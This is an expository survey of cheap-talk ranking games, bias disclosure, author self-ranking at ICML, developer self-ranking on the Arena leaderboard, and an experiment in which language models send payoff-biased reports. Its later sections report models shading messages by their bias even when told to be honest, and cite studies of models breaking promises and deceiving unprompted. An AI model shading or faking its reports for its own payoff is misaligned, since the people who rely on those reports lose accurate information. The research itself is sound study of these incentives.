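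To see why, take two uniform tools, A and B, with the same very large bias and weights of 1 and 0.9. The adviser mainly wants to raise the weighted total of the valuations. If one message led to a higher weighted total, the adviser would always send it, so all messages must lead to the same weighted total. The adviser's smaller concern for accuracy then decides which message to send. Because the biases are equal, that choice depends on the difference between the tools' qualities. Messages about this difference keep the unweighted total at 1, so a message that raises A's valuation lowers B's by the same amount. But because the weights are unequal, this changes the weighted total, which must stay the same.

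They don't conflict when the weights are equal, which is why the basic ranking is credible at any bias. They also don't conflict for a seller on commission, who doesn't care about accuracy and can compare the tools along a line of any slope. The adviser with a very large bias has nearly the same payoff as that seller. The gain from misreporting is therefore small compared with the gain from higher valuations, but it is enough to break the equilibrium. As with Diehl and Kuzmics's objection to indifferent sellers, how much this matters in practice depends on whether advisers act on relatively small advantages.

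Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, show that for some distributions, a large enough conflict between sender and receiver leads the receiver to take the same action with probability close to 1 in every equilibrium. The reason they give is that news about one dimension often reveals something about another. A supplement extends the result to a broad family of single-peaked payoffs.

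These results are compatible with Chakraborty and Harbaugh's theorems, which fix the bias and show that small enough differences between the items do no harm, whereas Levy and Razin fix the differences and let the bias grow. With weights of 1 and 0.9, the two-message equilibrium exists at a bias of 1 but disappears at 4.75. With weights of 1 and 0.99, it lasts until the bias is almost 50. Unequal biases have the same effect if they grow in proportion. If the bias on A is always 10% higher than on B, the gap reaches 1/2 when the bias on B is 5. Levy and Razin's result does not apply to the fourth theorem, which keeps the biases within a fixed range.

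A bias of 5 is very large on a quality scale from 0 to 1, so the optimistic results are more relevant for moderately biased advisers. Levy and Razin also suggest a remedy if the user can make binding promises. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.9, the user could promise to keep the weighted total fixed, so the adviser would have no reason to distort the comparison.

### When the user doesn't know the bias

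So far the user has known which tool the adviser favours and by how much. Surprisingly, knowing this can leave the user worse off.

If the bias gap is again 0.1 and the user knows only that A and B are equally likely to be the favourite, the user has no reason to discount praise for one tool more than praise for the other. An adviser who favours A then ranks B first if B is better by more than 0.10, compared with 0.255 when the user knows the favourite. The user values the tool ranked first at 0.66 and the other at 0.34. The expected squared error is 0.0571 per tool, compared with 0.0590 when the favourite is known. Knowing the favourite lets the user correct for it, but the adviser responds by tilting the ranking further towards the favourite, and in this example that adds more error than the correction removes.

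Li and Madarász (2008) found that disclosure can also hurt in the single-item game. According to *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024), this happens if the receiver's utility function is concave enough.

The user may not be able to rely on the adviser to disclose a bias, even when disclosure would help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues study an adviser who can make a cheap-talk statement about their own bias before learning the quality of a single item. They prove that a lone adviser never reveals the bias in a pure-strategy equilibrium where the later advice has any influence. For example, suppose the bias is either 0.05 or 0.1, and each claim is followed by the most informative equilibrium for the claimed bias. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 expects a loss of 0.041 after admitting it and 0.024 after claiming 0.05. If the user rewarded the admission with an equilibrium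 favourable enough to induce it, an adviser with a bias of 0.05 would be tempted to claim 0.1.

Two advisers competing for the same job can reveal their biases in equilibrium, under some conditions on what the rejected adviser receives. What an adviser says about their own bias then affects their chance of being hired as well as how the user interprets their advice. The user can adjust that chance to make honesty worthwhile.

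### An experiment with biased and unbiased experts

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested several of these predictions on business students at Indiana University in 2011. In each round, a "consultant" knew which of two projects, A or B, was better and recommended one to a "client". The better project normally paid the client $10 and the other nothing. The client could instead take an outside option worth $0 to $10, and only the client knew its value. The consultant earned money only if the client chose one of the projects.

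There were four treatments:

- **Equal incentives:** the consultant earned $8 from either project.
- **Known favourite:** the consultant earned $10 from A and $5 from B.
- **Hidden incentives:** each consultant was equally likely to have either of these two pay schemes, and the client did not know which.
- **Unequal values:** the consultant earned $8 from either project, but B paid the client only $5 when it was the better one.

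The theory predicts that a higher commission on A will make the client less willing to accept a recommendation of A. If nobody minds lying, the consultant's commission times the chance of acceptance must be the same for both recommendations. With a commission 50% higher on A, for example, the consultant would falsely recommend A in half the cases where B was better. A recommendation of A would then be right two-thirds of the time, and the client would accept it two-thirds as often as a recommendation of B. At the two-to-one ratio in the experiment, a consultant who didn't mind lying would always recommend A, and the advice would be worthless. Chung and Harbaugh expected some subjects to dislike lying, so they predicted only the direction of each change.

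The experiment had four sessions of 20 subjects each. All subjects played the four treatments in the same order, with ten rounds per treatment. The table shows the results for the last five rounds of each treatment.

| Treatment | Recommended A when B was better | Recommended B when A was better | Clients accepted A | Clients accepted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incentives | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
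| Known favourite | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Hidden incentives, biased consultants | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Hidden incentives, unbiased consultants | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
| Unequal values | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

With equal incentives, clients accepted 79% of recommendations. Without advice, they would in theory have chosen one of the two projects only half the time, so the recommendations benefited the consultants.

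Clients accepted A much less often when they knew it was the consultant's favourite. They discounted the advice too much. Given how often consultants lied, a risk-neutral client would have accepted A 68% of the time instead of 45%. Chung and Harbaugh contrast this with an earlier experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, in which people discounted advice from openly biased experts too little. Risk aversion may explain part of the difference, since the outside option was a sure payment.

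Hidden incentives changed the behaviour of the unbiased consultants most. They earned the same from either project, yet they recommended B 51% of the time when A was better, compared with 10% when clients knew their incentives. A client who suspects a bias towards A is more likely to accept B, so an unbiased consultant can make more sales by recommending B. Chung and Harbaugh call this "political correctness", after a similar argument by the economist Stephen Morris.

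In theory this can destroy communication. Suppose biased consultants always recommend A and unbiased ones are honest. A recommendation of A is then right two-thirds of the time and a recommendation of B is always right, so unbiased consultants start recommending B even when A is better. If they do this in half of those cases, a recommendation of B is right only two-thirds of the time. But a recommendation of A is now right only 60% of the time, because fewer of those recommendations come from unbiased consultants, so unbiased consultants still prefer to recommend B. If nobody minds lying, this continues until the client learns nothing from either recommendation.

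The students stopped well short of that. Even so, about 34% of recommendations were false when incentives were hidden, compared with an average of about 19% in the two treatments where the incentives were the same but clients knew them. Disclosure made advice more honest in this experiment, unlike in the example with an unknown favourite, because clients suspected only A rather than both options equally.

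Clients don't seem to have realized that unbiased consultants would lie. They accepted 72% of recommendations for B when incentives were hidden, slightly more than the 66% that would have been best for a risk-neutral client. But this evidence is weak, because Chung and Harbaugh treated each session as one observation and so had only four, and the acceptance rate for B did not differ significantly from the rates in the first two treatments. The treatments also ran in a fixed order, so when biased consultants lied more with their incentives hidden, they had also had more practice.

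Over all the rounds, 7 of the 40 consultants lied at least 80% of the time when, according to the theory, they had a financial reason to, while 8 lied less than 20% of the time. Clients still benefited from the advice, earning an average of $27.42, compared with an expected $20 if they had ignored it. They would have earned $37.50 if the consultants had been honest and the clients had responded in the best way.

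Chung and Harbaugh conclude that the results support removing biased incentives or at least disclosing them, but they have two reservations. Disclosure rules may lead firms to change the commissions they pay, as Inderst and Ottaviani showed in 2012. Even equal, public incentives also don't guarantee honest advice. The experiment's highest rate of false recommendations, 62%, came from the treatment with unequal values, where consultants earned the same from both projects but pandered towards the one clients already preferred.

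## Self-rankings combined with outside evidence

A receiver often has evidence besides the sender's report, like the buyer who could check one attribute. A conference has reviewers' scores for an author's papers, and a public leaderboard has users' votes on a developer's AI models. This evidence is noisy, while the author or developer may know quite well which of their own items is best. The receiver can announce a rule for combining the scores or votes with the sender's own ranking, and then ask for the ranking. Unlike in cheap talk, the receiver must follow the rule even if another use of the ranking looks better afterwards.

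### The Isotonic Mechanism

Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, proposed such a rule for large machine-learning conferences, where reviewers often disagree and many authors submit several papers at once. Before the reviews come in, the author ranks her papers from best to worst. Paper $i$ has a true score $R_i$, and the reviewers give it $y_i = R_i + z_i$, where $z_i$ is noise. The conference then replaces the reviewers' scores with the closest set of scores that agrees with her ranking $\pi$:

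$$\min_{r}\ \sum_i (y_i - r_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_{\pi(1)} \ge r_{\pi(2)} \ge \dots \ge r_{\pi(n)}$$

Statisticians call this isotonic regression. If the reviewers' scores already agree with the author's ranking, they stay the same. Otherwise the procedure averages the scores of neighbouring papers that are out of order, and repeats this until the scores no longer contradict the ranking. Suppose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author ranks the third paper above the second but otherwise agrees with the reviewers' order. The final scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

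Averaging never changes the total, which is 22 both before and after. The author's ranking therefore affects only how spread out her scores are.

Su assumes that the author knows the true order of her papers and that the noise is exchangeable, meaning that its distribution stays the same when any papers swap labels. He also assumes that her payoff is the sum of $U(r_i)$ over her papers, where $U$ never decreases and is convex, so each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. He assumes convexity because a very high score can turn a poster into a talk or an award, which helps a paper much more than a small improvement to a lower score.

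An author with a convex payoff prefers unequal scores to equal ones with the same total. If $U(r) = r^2$, scores of 7 and 5 give her a payoff of 74, while two scores of 6 give her 72. With two papers, the conference averages the scores only when the reviewers contradict her ranking, so she wants to report the true ranking, which the reviewers are most likely to confirm.

The proof for more papers compares running totals. Because the noise is exchangeable, Su can attach the same noise to each position in the ranking, whichever paper the author puts there. For every $k$, the total for the first $k$ positions is then at least as high under the true ranking as under any other. Su shows that the projection preserves this property. An inequality of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya then implies that a convex payoff is at least as high under the true ranking.

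Like the seller, this author has state-independent preferences. Those preferences made the seller indifferent between a true and a false cheap-talk ranking, but the reviewers' scores give the author a reason to rank her papers honestly. If no two papers are equally good and $U$ is strictly convex, every false ranking leaves her strictly worse off.

A true ranking also lowers the scores' expected squared error, or at least doesn't raise it. The score lists that agree with the ranking form a convex set containing the true scores, and projecting a point onto a convex set never moves it further from any point inside. For normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a fixed distance $V$ between the best and worst papers, Su finds that the worst-case total error grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}\sigma^{4/3}V^{2/3}$ when $n$ is large, while the raw scores have a total error of $n\sigma^2$. An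 author with eight times as many papers therefore has eight times the raw error but only about twice the corrected error. The ranking adds little if the papers differ so much that the reviewers already put them in the right order.

### Why the author can credibly report only comparisons

*A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism* (Su, 2022) proves that a full ranking is the most detailed report a conference can ask for if the author is to be truthful for every convex payoff. In its model, the conference divides the possible true scores into sets however it likes, and the author picks one. The conference then moves the reviewers' scores to the nearest point in that set. Truthfulness for every convex payoff requires all the boundaries between sets to have the form $x_i = x_j$, so the author's answer can depend only on which papers are better than which. An author with a single paper has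 nothing to compare it with, so she can't credibly report anything.

For example, suppose the noise is negligible and the conference asks an author whether their two papers' scores add up to more than 10. If the total is slightly less, the author will still answer yes, because that raises both final scores.

Suppose the conference asks whether paper A is better than paper B by more than 1 point, and the true scores are 6 and 5.2. An honest "no" leaves the scores unchanged, but a "yes" moves them to 6.1 and 5.1. The total is the same and the spread is larger, so an author with a strictly convex payoff exaggerates the gap. If the boundary is instead where the two papers' scores are equal, an extra point is worth the same on either paper, so she gains nothing by shifting a little from one to the other.

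Su's limit applies to a conference that knows only that the author's payoff is convex. If the conference knew the exact payoff function, it could sometimes ask for more. Similarly, a plain cheap-talk ranking was credible for many payoffs, while a claim about the size of the gap was credible for only some. Su also finds that some questions made of comparisons give the author a reason to lie, although asking only for the best paper does not.

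### An author who counts acceptances

Convexity fails for an author who only wants as many papers accepted as possible. Her payoff jumps at the acceptance threshold and is flat on both sides, so once a paper clears the threshold, a higher score gains her nothing.

Suppose her three papers have true scores of 2, −1 and −1, the reviewers make no errors, and the conference accepts every paper with a final score of at least 0.

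| Where she ranks the best paper | Final scores, in her order | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, −1, −1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 2 |
| Last | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

Ranking the best paper last makes the reviewers' scores contradict the author's ranking as much as possible. The conference then averages all three scores, and the strong paper's score raises the two weak ones to the threshold. An author with the convex payoff $\max(0, r)$ would get 2 from the true ranking and 0 from this one.

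The lie is riskier if the reviewers make small errors. The average is then as likely to fall just below 0 as just above it, so she gets either three acceptances or none. But lying still gets her 1.5 acceptances on average, compared with one if she tells the truth.

Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su (2023), in *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review*, describe this strategy for an author with one outstanding paper and several borderline ones. They propose reviewing an author's papers in the order she gives. In the simplest version, the conference reviews the next paper only if it has accepted the previous one. The author in the example gets one paper accepted if she ranks truthfully, but none if she ranks a weak paper first, because the review stops when that paper is rejected.

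Zhang and colleagues prove that honest ranking is optimal under this rule if the author's payoff is the total value to her of her accepted papers and a better paper is worth at least as much to her as a worse one. In the simplest version, one mistaken rejection also causes every lower-ranked paper to be rejected. Milder versions let the review scores determine the chance of continuing to the next paper, or let good scores offset later bad ones. In simulations based on submissions to another conference, ICLR, from 2021 to 2023, sequential review reduced reviewing work by about 20% without lowering the accepted papers' overall quality.

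### What authors' rankings added at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has tested how informative authors' rankings of their own papers are. For *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed authors right after the 2023 submission deadline and told them that their answers would not affect any decision. The survey collected 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions.

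The authors' rankings predicted review scores, but far from perfectly. On a ten-point scale, the papers that authors ranked highest averaged 4.80 before the authors replied to the reviews, and those they ranked lowest averaged 4.50. For 42% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one. On average, authors had estimated the chance of this at 37%.

To measure accuracy, Su and colleagues picked one review of each paper at random as the raw score and used the average of its other reviews as a stand-in for its true score. Most papers have several authors who may rank them differently, so the researchers tried three ways of combining the rankings.

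| Method | Squared error | Reduction | Honest ranking optimal under some conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.57 | – | – |
| Correct the scores separately for each author, then average | 1.97 | 23% | not in general |
| Use the longest ranking first, then remove its papers and repeat | 2.02 | 21% | yes |
| Average only within groups of papers that share the same authors | 2.07 | 19% | yes |

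Noise in the stand-in inflates every error in the table by the same amount, so the true error probably fell by a larger percentage. But the baseline is a single review, and conferences normally average three or four. That average is less noisy, so a ranking would probably improve on it by less.

The comparison with raw scores also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the authors' knowledge. If two papers are equally good, a ranking chosen by coin toss reduces the expected squared error by a quarter. Half the time, the ranking contradicts the reviewers' scores, so the mechanism averages them, and the average has half the squared error of a single score. Random rankings would help less with real papers, which differ in quality, but some of the improvement could come from averaging alone.

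Other results are better evidence that authors know something useful. Of the 84 ranked papers that ICML chose for talks, 69% had at least one author who ranked them first. By comparison, the 1,342 rankings covered 2,592 papers, so barring ties, at most 52% of those papers could have been ranked first. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, Su and Su report that the papers authors ranked highest received twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' top choice. Authors may have promoted their favourites more, but Su and Su say that the result held after controlling for possible confounding factors.

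None of this tests whether authors would be honest if their rankings counted. Only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking in that case. The team repeated the survey in 2024, when 5,665 authors took part and ranked 2,184 submissions, and in 2025, when it collected 3,749 rankings of 3,171 submissions.

### Criticisms and the 2026 policy

In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reply to several researchers whom a journal invited to comment on the 2023 experiment. Some commentators raised the threshold problem. Others pointed out that authors may favour their first-author papers, or that a professor may favour a graduating student's paper. A laboratory head who ranks many papers could in effect decide which of the lab's members get published. Authors can also learn from year to year how the system responds, and they might submit weak extra papers just to change the ranking.

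Su and colleagues accept that these incentives are more complex than those in the theory. They recommend starting with low-stakes uses and running experiments in which the rankings have consequences.

Another criticism is that the mechanism helps prolific authors more, because longer rankings are more informative. Only 24% of the authors at ICML 2023 had more than one submission, but 77% of the papers had at least one such author, so the mechanism could cover most papers. Su and colleagues also tried splitting long rankings into smaller groups by topic. This raised the error for the two authors with 17 papers each from 1.00 to 1.35, compared with 2.16 for raw scores, and slightly lowered the error for authors with two papers. The overall reduction in error was still about 21%.

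ICML 2026, which received 26,600 submissions, used self-rankings to decide which reviews needed a second look. Authors with several papers could choose to rank them. The conference used these rankings to calculate corrected scores, then sorted papers by how far the corrected scores differed from the reviewers' scores. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews, saw whether the difference was large or small but not whether it was positive or negative. They could then re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer.

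This limits the damage from a false ranking, which can't directly raise a paper's score. But it also weakens the case that authors will be honest. Su and Su cite the truthfulness theorem in support of the policy. That theorem assumes that authors are rewarded according to their corrected scores, but under the policy, a ranking mainly affects how much scrutiny a paper gets. An author who expects rejection and wants a second look could reverse her ranking, because a false ranking contradicts the reviewers more often.

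The conference also combined coauthors' rankings by simple averaging. This had the lowest error in 2023, but it is the only method in the table that doesn't generally make honesty optimal.

Su and colleagues describe a randomized experiment at ICML 2026 in which corrected scores inform decisions. In May, they expected to report the findings later in the year. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the mechanism's inventor, who was also the conference's Integrity Chair in 2026, and his collaborators.

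### Developers ranking their own models

On the leaderboard site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Arena estimates a score $R_j$ for each model with the Bradley–Terry model, in which model $j$ beats model $k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_j}+e^{R_k}}.$$

The differences between models are small. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. A model's rank therefore depends partly on luck, and a developer can improve its odds by submitting copies of the same model. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

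Hays and colleagues simulated this with Arena's published scores from January 2026. With one extra copy, some models rose by seven places or more. The gains were largest in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had received fewer than 30 votes on average.

The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires every developer to rank its own models. The leaderboard then caps each model's score at the lowest score of any model the developer ranked above it. For example, if a developer ranks its models A, B, C, and the votes give them scores of 1.2, 1.5 and 0.9, the corrected scores are 1.2, 1.2 and 0.9.

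The Isotonic Mechanism would give A and B their average, 1.35. If A and B were copies of one model, B's lucky score would raise A's, and the developer would still gain by submitting the copy. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the copy ranked first keeps its own score and the other copy can't exceed it. The developer has to rank the copies before the votes come in, so a second copy doesn't give it a second chance at a lucky score, and the leaderboard's operator doesn't need to identify copies to prevent this.

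Hays and colleagues prove that a developer who does anything other than submit each distinct model once can gain at most a small amount. The possible gain shrinks towards zero as the numbers of models and votes per pair grow, whatever rankings the developers submit. A small gain remains possible because a copy gives every other model a new opponent, which slightly changes all the estimated scores. In the simulations, the average gain from copies was about zero, though a few models rose by up to two places.

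If developers rank their models correctly, the correction never increases the largest error on the leaderboard. A model's true score is the lowest among that model and all models at least as good. So if every estimate is within 0.2 of its model's true score, the lowest estimate in that group is also within 0.2 of the lowest true score. In simulations with imperfect rankings, the corrected leaderboard remained more accurate than the ordinary one until the developers' mistakes were very large.

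### When a developer still gains by misranking

A developer may care about several leaderboards, such as one for all models and one for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose its closed model A is slightly better than its open model B. Neither can win overall, but B might win among open models. The votes happen to give A 0.80 and B 0.95, while the best rival open model gets 0.90. If the developer has ranked A first, B's score falls to 0.80 and B loses to the rival. If it has ranked B first, B keeps its 0.95 and wins.

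The developer therefore has a reason to put B first, so that an unlucky result for A can't pull B down. With enough votes, this incentive hardly matters because A's estimated score is unlikely to fall below B's, but the developers' rankings are also less necessary then.

Hays and colleagues offer a version that applies the correction separately within each leaderboard, so Model A has no effect on the open-model leaderboard. They prove that honest ranking is optimal in this version for any number of votes, as long as the developer submits each model once. But two models can appear in a different order on different leaderboards, which might confuse users.

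Another version is for developers who don't know which of their models is better. It ignores a developer's ranking of two models once the models' confidence intervals no longer overlap, so wrong rankings matter less as votes accumulate. Developers could also test their models privately before ranking them, as long as the leaderboard doesn't reuse the votes from those tests.

These results assume that all the models are submitted at once. On a real leaderboard, a developer could submit a copy, see how it scores, and then add another copy ranked above it, repeating this until one scores well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave that problem open. Their evidence comes from proofs and simulations in which votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so it doesn't show how developers would behave on a live leaderboard.

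### A user comparing two chatbots

A user who votes on a chatbot leaderboard may not know the right answer. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies whether such a user can still reward the better-informed chatbot. In the model, the user makes the comparison, with her own background knowledge as the outside evidence, and neither chatbot ranks anything.

The correct answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One chatbot has access to the source and knows the answer. The other has no information but can produce a plausible answer. Both answer at the same time, and each is rewarded only if the user picks it. The user has a rough estimate of the correct answer, which is off by at most $e$ in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. She wants to pick the informed chatbot.

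With $e = 0.3$, a user whose rough idea of the answer is 0.6 can rule out any answer below 0.3 or above 0.9. If this rules out one chatbot's answer, she knows the other chatbot is informed. If it rules out neither, her evidence may not favour either chatbot.

Suppose the uninformed chatbot picks its answers at random from the whole range, and the user tosses a coin when both chatbots' answers are consistent with her rough idea. An answer near the middle is consistent with it 30% of the time, but an answer of 1 or −1 only 15% of the time. The uninformed chatbot would therefore do better with moderate answers. But if it never gave extreme answers, the user would know that any extreme answer came from the informed chatbot, so the uninformed chatbot would gain by giving them too.

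Hörner and Onuchic find an equilibrium in which the informed chatbot always tells the truth and the uninformed one picks at random from the whole range. When both answers survive, the user tends to choose the more extreme one. An uninformed answer at either end is therefore chosen 90% of the time if it survives, compared with 45% for one in the middle, but it is half as likely to survive. As a result, every answer gives the uninformed chatbot a 13.5% chance of selection, and the user picks the informed chatbot the other 86.5% of the time.

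The tie-breaking rule gives the informed chatbot no reason to exaggerate. Every answer has the same chance of surviving for a chatbot that knows nothing, but the informed chatbot knows which answer is certain to survive and would give up that advantage by answering falsely.

No other equilibrium gives the user a better chance of picking the informed chatbot, and she can't improve on it by committing to a different selection rule or staging a more elaborate debate. Unlike the Isotonic Mechanism, this equilibrium never requires her to follow a rule she would rather abandon, because she favours the extreme answer only when both answers are equally credible.

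For the same reason, though, nothing makes her favour it. The equilibrium depends on how an indifferent user breaks ties, and she would lose nothing immediately by preferring moderate answers. Hörner and Onuchic cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that human preference data reward answers that match users' existing beliefs. That suggests real users may not break ties as the equilibrium requires. Training chatbots with rewards proportional to how credible the user finds them would also fail, because two equally credible answers would earn the same reward, which would encourage moderate guesses.

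The model has other equilibria, including a babbling one. It assumes that exactly one chatbot is informed, that both chatbots know which one it is, and that the user must choose between them. If she could refuse both and commit to a rule in advance, she could get the chatbots to reveal which one was informed.

In some variations the informed chatbot still tells the truth, but the uninformed one gives more moderate answers. This happens when extreme answers are sufficiently unlikely to be correct, or when the user already trusts the uninformed chatbot more. Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing whether a chatbot with a strong reputation makes safer-looking errors than one without.

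The result also extends to two partly informed chatbots, provided that the worse-informed one has only a noisier version of the other's information. The proof no longer works if each chatbot has its own independent information about the answer, as two systems searching different sources might.

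## How language models report when their interests differ from the user's

If a sender and receiver both reason perfectly, and each expects the other to, a biased sender can convey no more about a single item than the most informative equilibrium allows. Human senders regularly exceed that limit in laboratory experiments. In a 2026 experiment, language models exceeded it by much more, though they exaggerated in much the same way as people.

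### Human senders

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had pairs of subjects play Crawford and Sobel's game with a true state of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less when their bias was larger. But their messages were still informative in the treatment with the largest bias, where babbling is the only equilibrium. When a sender in that treatment reported a 5, the true state was 1 in 44% of cases and averaged 3.25. It would have averaged 5 if the messages had carried no information.

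About three-quarters of the subjects fitted one of a few simple types. Some senders told the truth, while others named the action they wanted, which was the true state plus their bias. Some receivers subtracted the bias from the report. *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) found similar behaviour on a scale from 1 to 5. Biased senders reported a 1 in only 8% of rounds, although all five numbers were equally likely to be true.

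In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) found that receivers' actions followed the truth more closely when senders could write freely (a correlation of 0.64) than when they could send only numbers (0.47). This went against their suspicion that senders reveal too much because most experiments only let them send numbers, which makes it hard to be vague.

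A preference for honesty may explain little of this. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) had subjects play in teams of two and exchange opinions on what to do. In the vast majority of cases where senders told the truth, doing so was also the choice that would pay them best, given what they expected the receiver to do.

### Eight models as senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender. In each prompt, they gave the model a true quality between 0 and 1, its bias and the payoff formulas, and asked for one short message to the receiver. They tested biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, with the same 200 randomly drawn qualities in each condition. They used a neutral prompt, a prompt instructing the model to maximize its own payoff, and a prompt stating that accurate and honest communication was important.

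The original plan, fixed before any data came in, covered 12,000 messages from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. With two further prompts, described below, the total came to 39,569 calls.

To measure information, they divided the quality scale into 20 equal bins and calculated how much a message reduced uncertainty about which bin the quality was in. A score of 1 means the messages identify the bin, and 0 means they reveal nothing about it. The table shows averages for the three basic prompts and leaves out Llama, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

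| Bias $b$ | Information in the models' messages | Information in the most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The models revealed less as their bias grew, but they still revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium allows. Telling them to maximize their payoff rather than be honest made almost no difference to how much they revealed.

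Most messages were plain numbers, usually equal to the true quality plus the bias. When the quality was 0.50 and the bias was 0.04, a typical message was "0.54". With no bias, every model reported the exact quality. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the quality plus the bias, so at that level the models exaggerated even when the prompt stressed honesty.

The second type of human sender did this too, and it is the best strategy against a receiver who takes the number at face value. That receiver takes the sender's ideal action, with a squared error of about $b^2$. At a bias of 0.12 the error is 0.0144, less than half the 0.0352 in the most informative equilibrium. Even a user who trusts these models completely would therefore learn more from them than is possible when both user and adviser are sophisticated.

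A user who knew the bias could subtract it and do even better, until the model responded by exaggerating more. The models couldn't learn to exaggerate more in this way because each message was a one-off.

The exaggeration was less regular at higher biases. If every message had equaled the quality plus the bias, a receiver who had learned the pattern could have recovered the quality exactly, and the sender's loss would have been $b^2$. At a bias of 0.12, $b^2$ is 0.0144, but the median loss was 0.0163. If the receiver's estimates were right on average, the extra 0.0019 is the receiver's squared error, which means the typical error was about 0.04.

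### Telling the models about the equilibrium

The models might have revealed so much because they couldn't work out how to be strategically vague. To check this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues wrote a fourth prompt that explained that the equilibrium divides the scale into intervals and gave the correct number of intervals, but not their boundaries.

With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct equilibrium interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 did so in 20% to 64%. The four models without reasoning essentially never did.

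The reasoning models may not have derived the intervals themselves, because the formula for the boundaries is standard and was very likely in their training data. The fifth prompt tested this by asking for two intervals too many, a number for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction in 9% to 35% of its messages and stated an interval from the true equilibrium. The other models did so at most 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 mostly used the wrong number and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so it may have been producing however many intervals the prompt requested.

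The first analysis of the hinted messages was badly wrong because the researchers' program took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from that number to the true quality. This works for "0.54", but it reads "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, yet the program found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. When the researchers decoded each type of message separately, they found six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. They made this correction after seeing the data, but it doesn't affect the percentages for correct intervals, which come from checking the message text directly.

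### Why the models had no reason to be vague

The hint raised the models' loss as senders in 29 of 32 cases, across eight models and four positive biases. The simulated receiver had learned to interpret each model's messages from samples of them. Against that receiver, a model with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.0144 if it reveals everything and 0.0496 if it uses the equilibrium intervals. The receiver was not playing the equilibrium, so the equilibrium strategy was not necessarily the best response to it.

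Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether the models would be vague when vagueness served their interests. It also can't show that the models were trying to be helpful, because a self-interested sender facing a trusting user would have sent the same messages, and so would a system that added the two numbers in the prompt.

The larger limitation of this preprint is that the payoff existed only as a formula in the prompt. The models gained nothing from a higher payoff, and nobody had trained them to seek one. A sales assistant whose training rewarded purchases might behave quite differently from a model that reads one sentence about its bias. In real advice, quality and bias are also rarely given as exact numbers.

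Other experiments give less reason to rely on models' openness, but they test messages about what the sender will do next rather than the quality of something the sender knows. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises when it serves their interests. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) measures how often 18 models announce one move in a simple game and then make another.

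### What exaggeration does to the order

Suppose a model scores two tools separately and adds 0.12 to each. A user who takes the scores at face value will overvalue both tools but put them in the right order. The user doesn't need to know the bias, or even that there is one. More generally, the order survives any exaggeration that applies the same increasing rule to every tool. (If scores can't go above 1, two tools that are both better than 0.88 will tie, but that affects only 1.4% of pairs.)

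The order is less safe if the model exaggerates more for one tool than for another. Let the qualities of A and B be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the model add $g$ more to A's score than to B's. The scores are then in the wrong order when B is better than A by less than $g$. B is better by more than $g$ with probability $(1-g)^2/2$, and B is better by any amount with probability 1/2, so the probability of a mistake is

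$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{(1-g)^2}{2} = g - \frac{g^2}{2}.$$

For $g = 0.1$ this is 0.095, so a naive reader gets the order wrong 9.5% of the time. Every mistake favours A.

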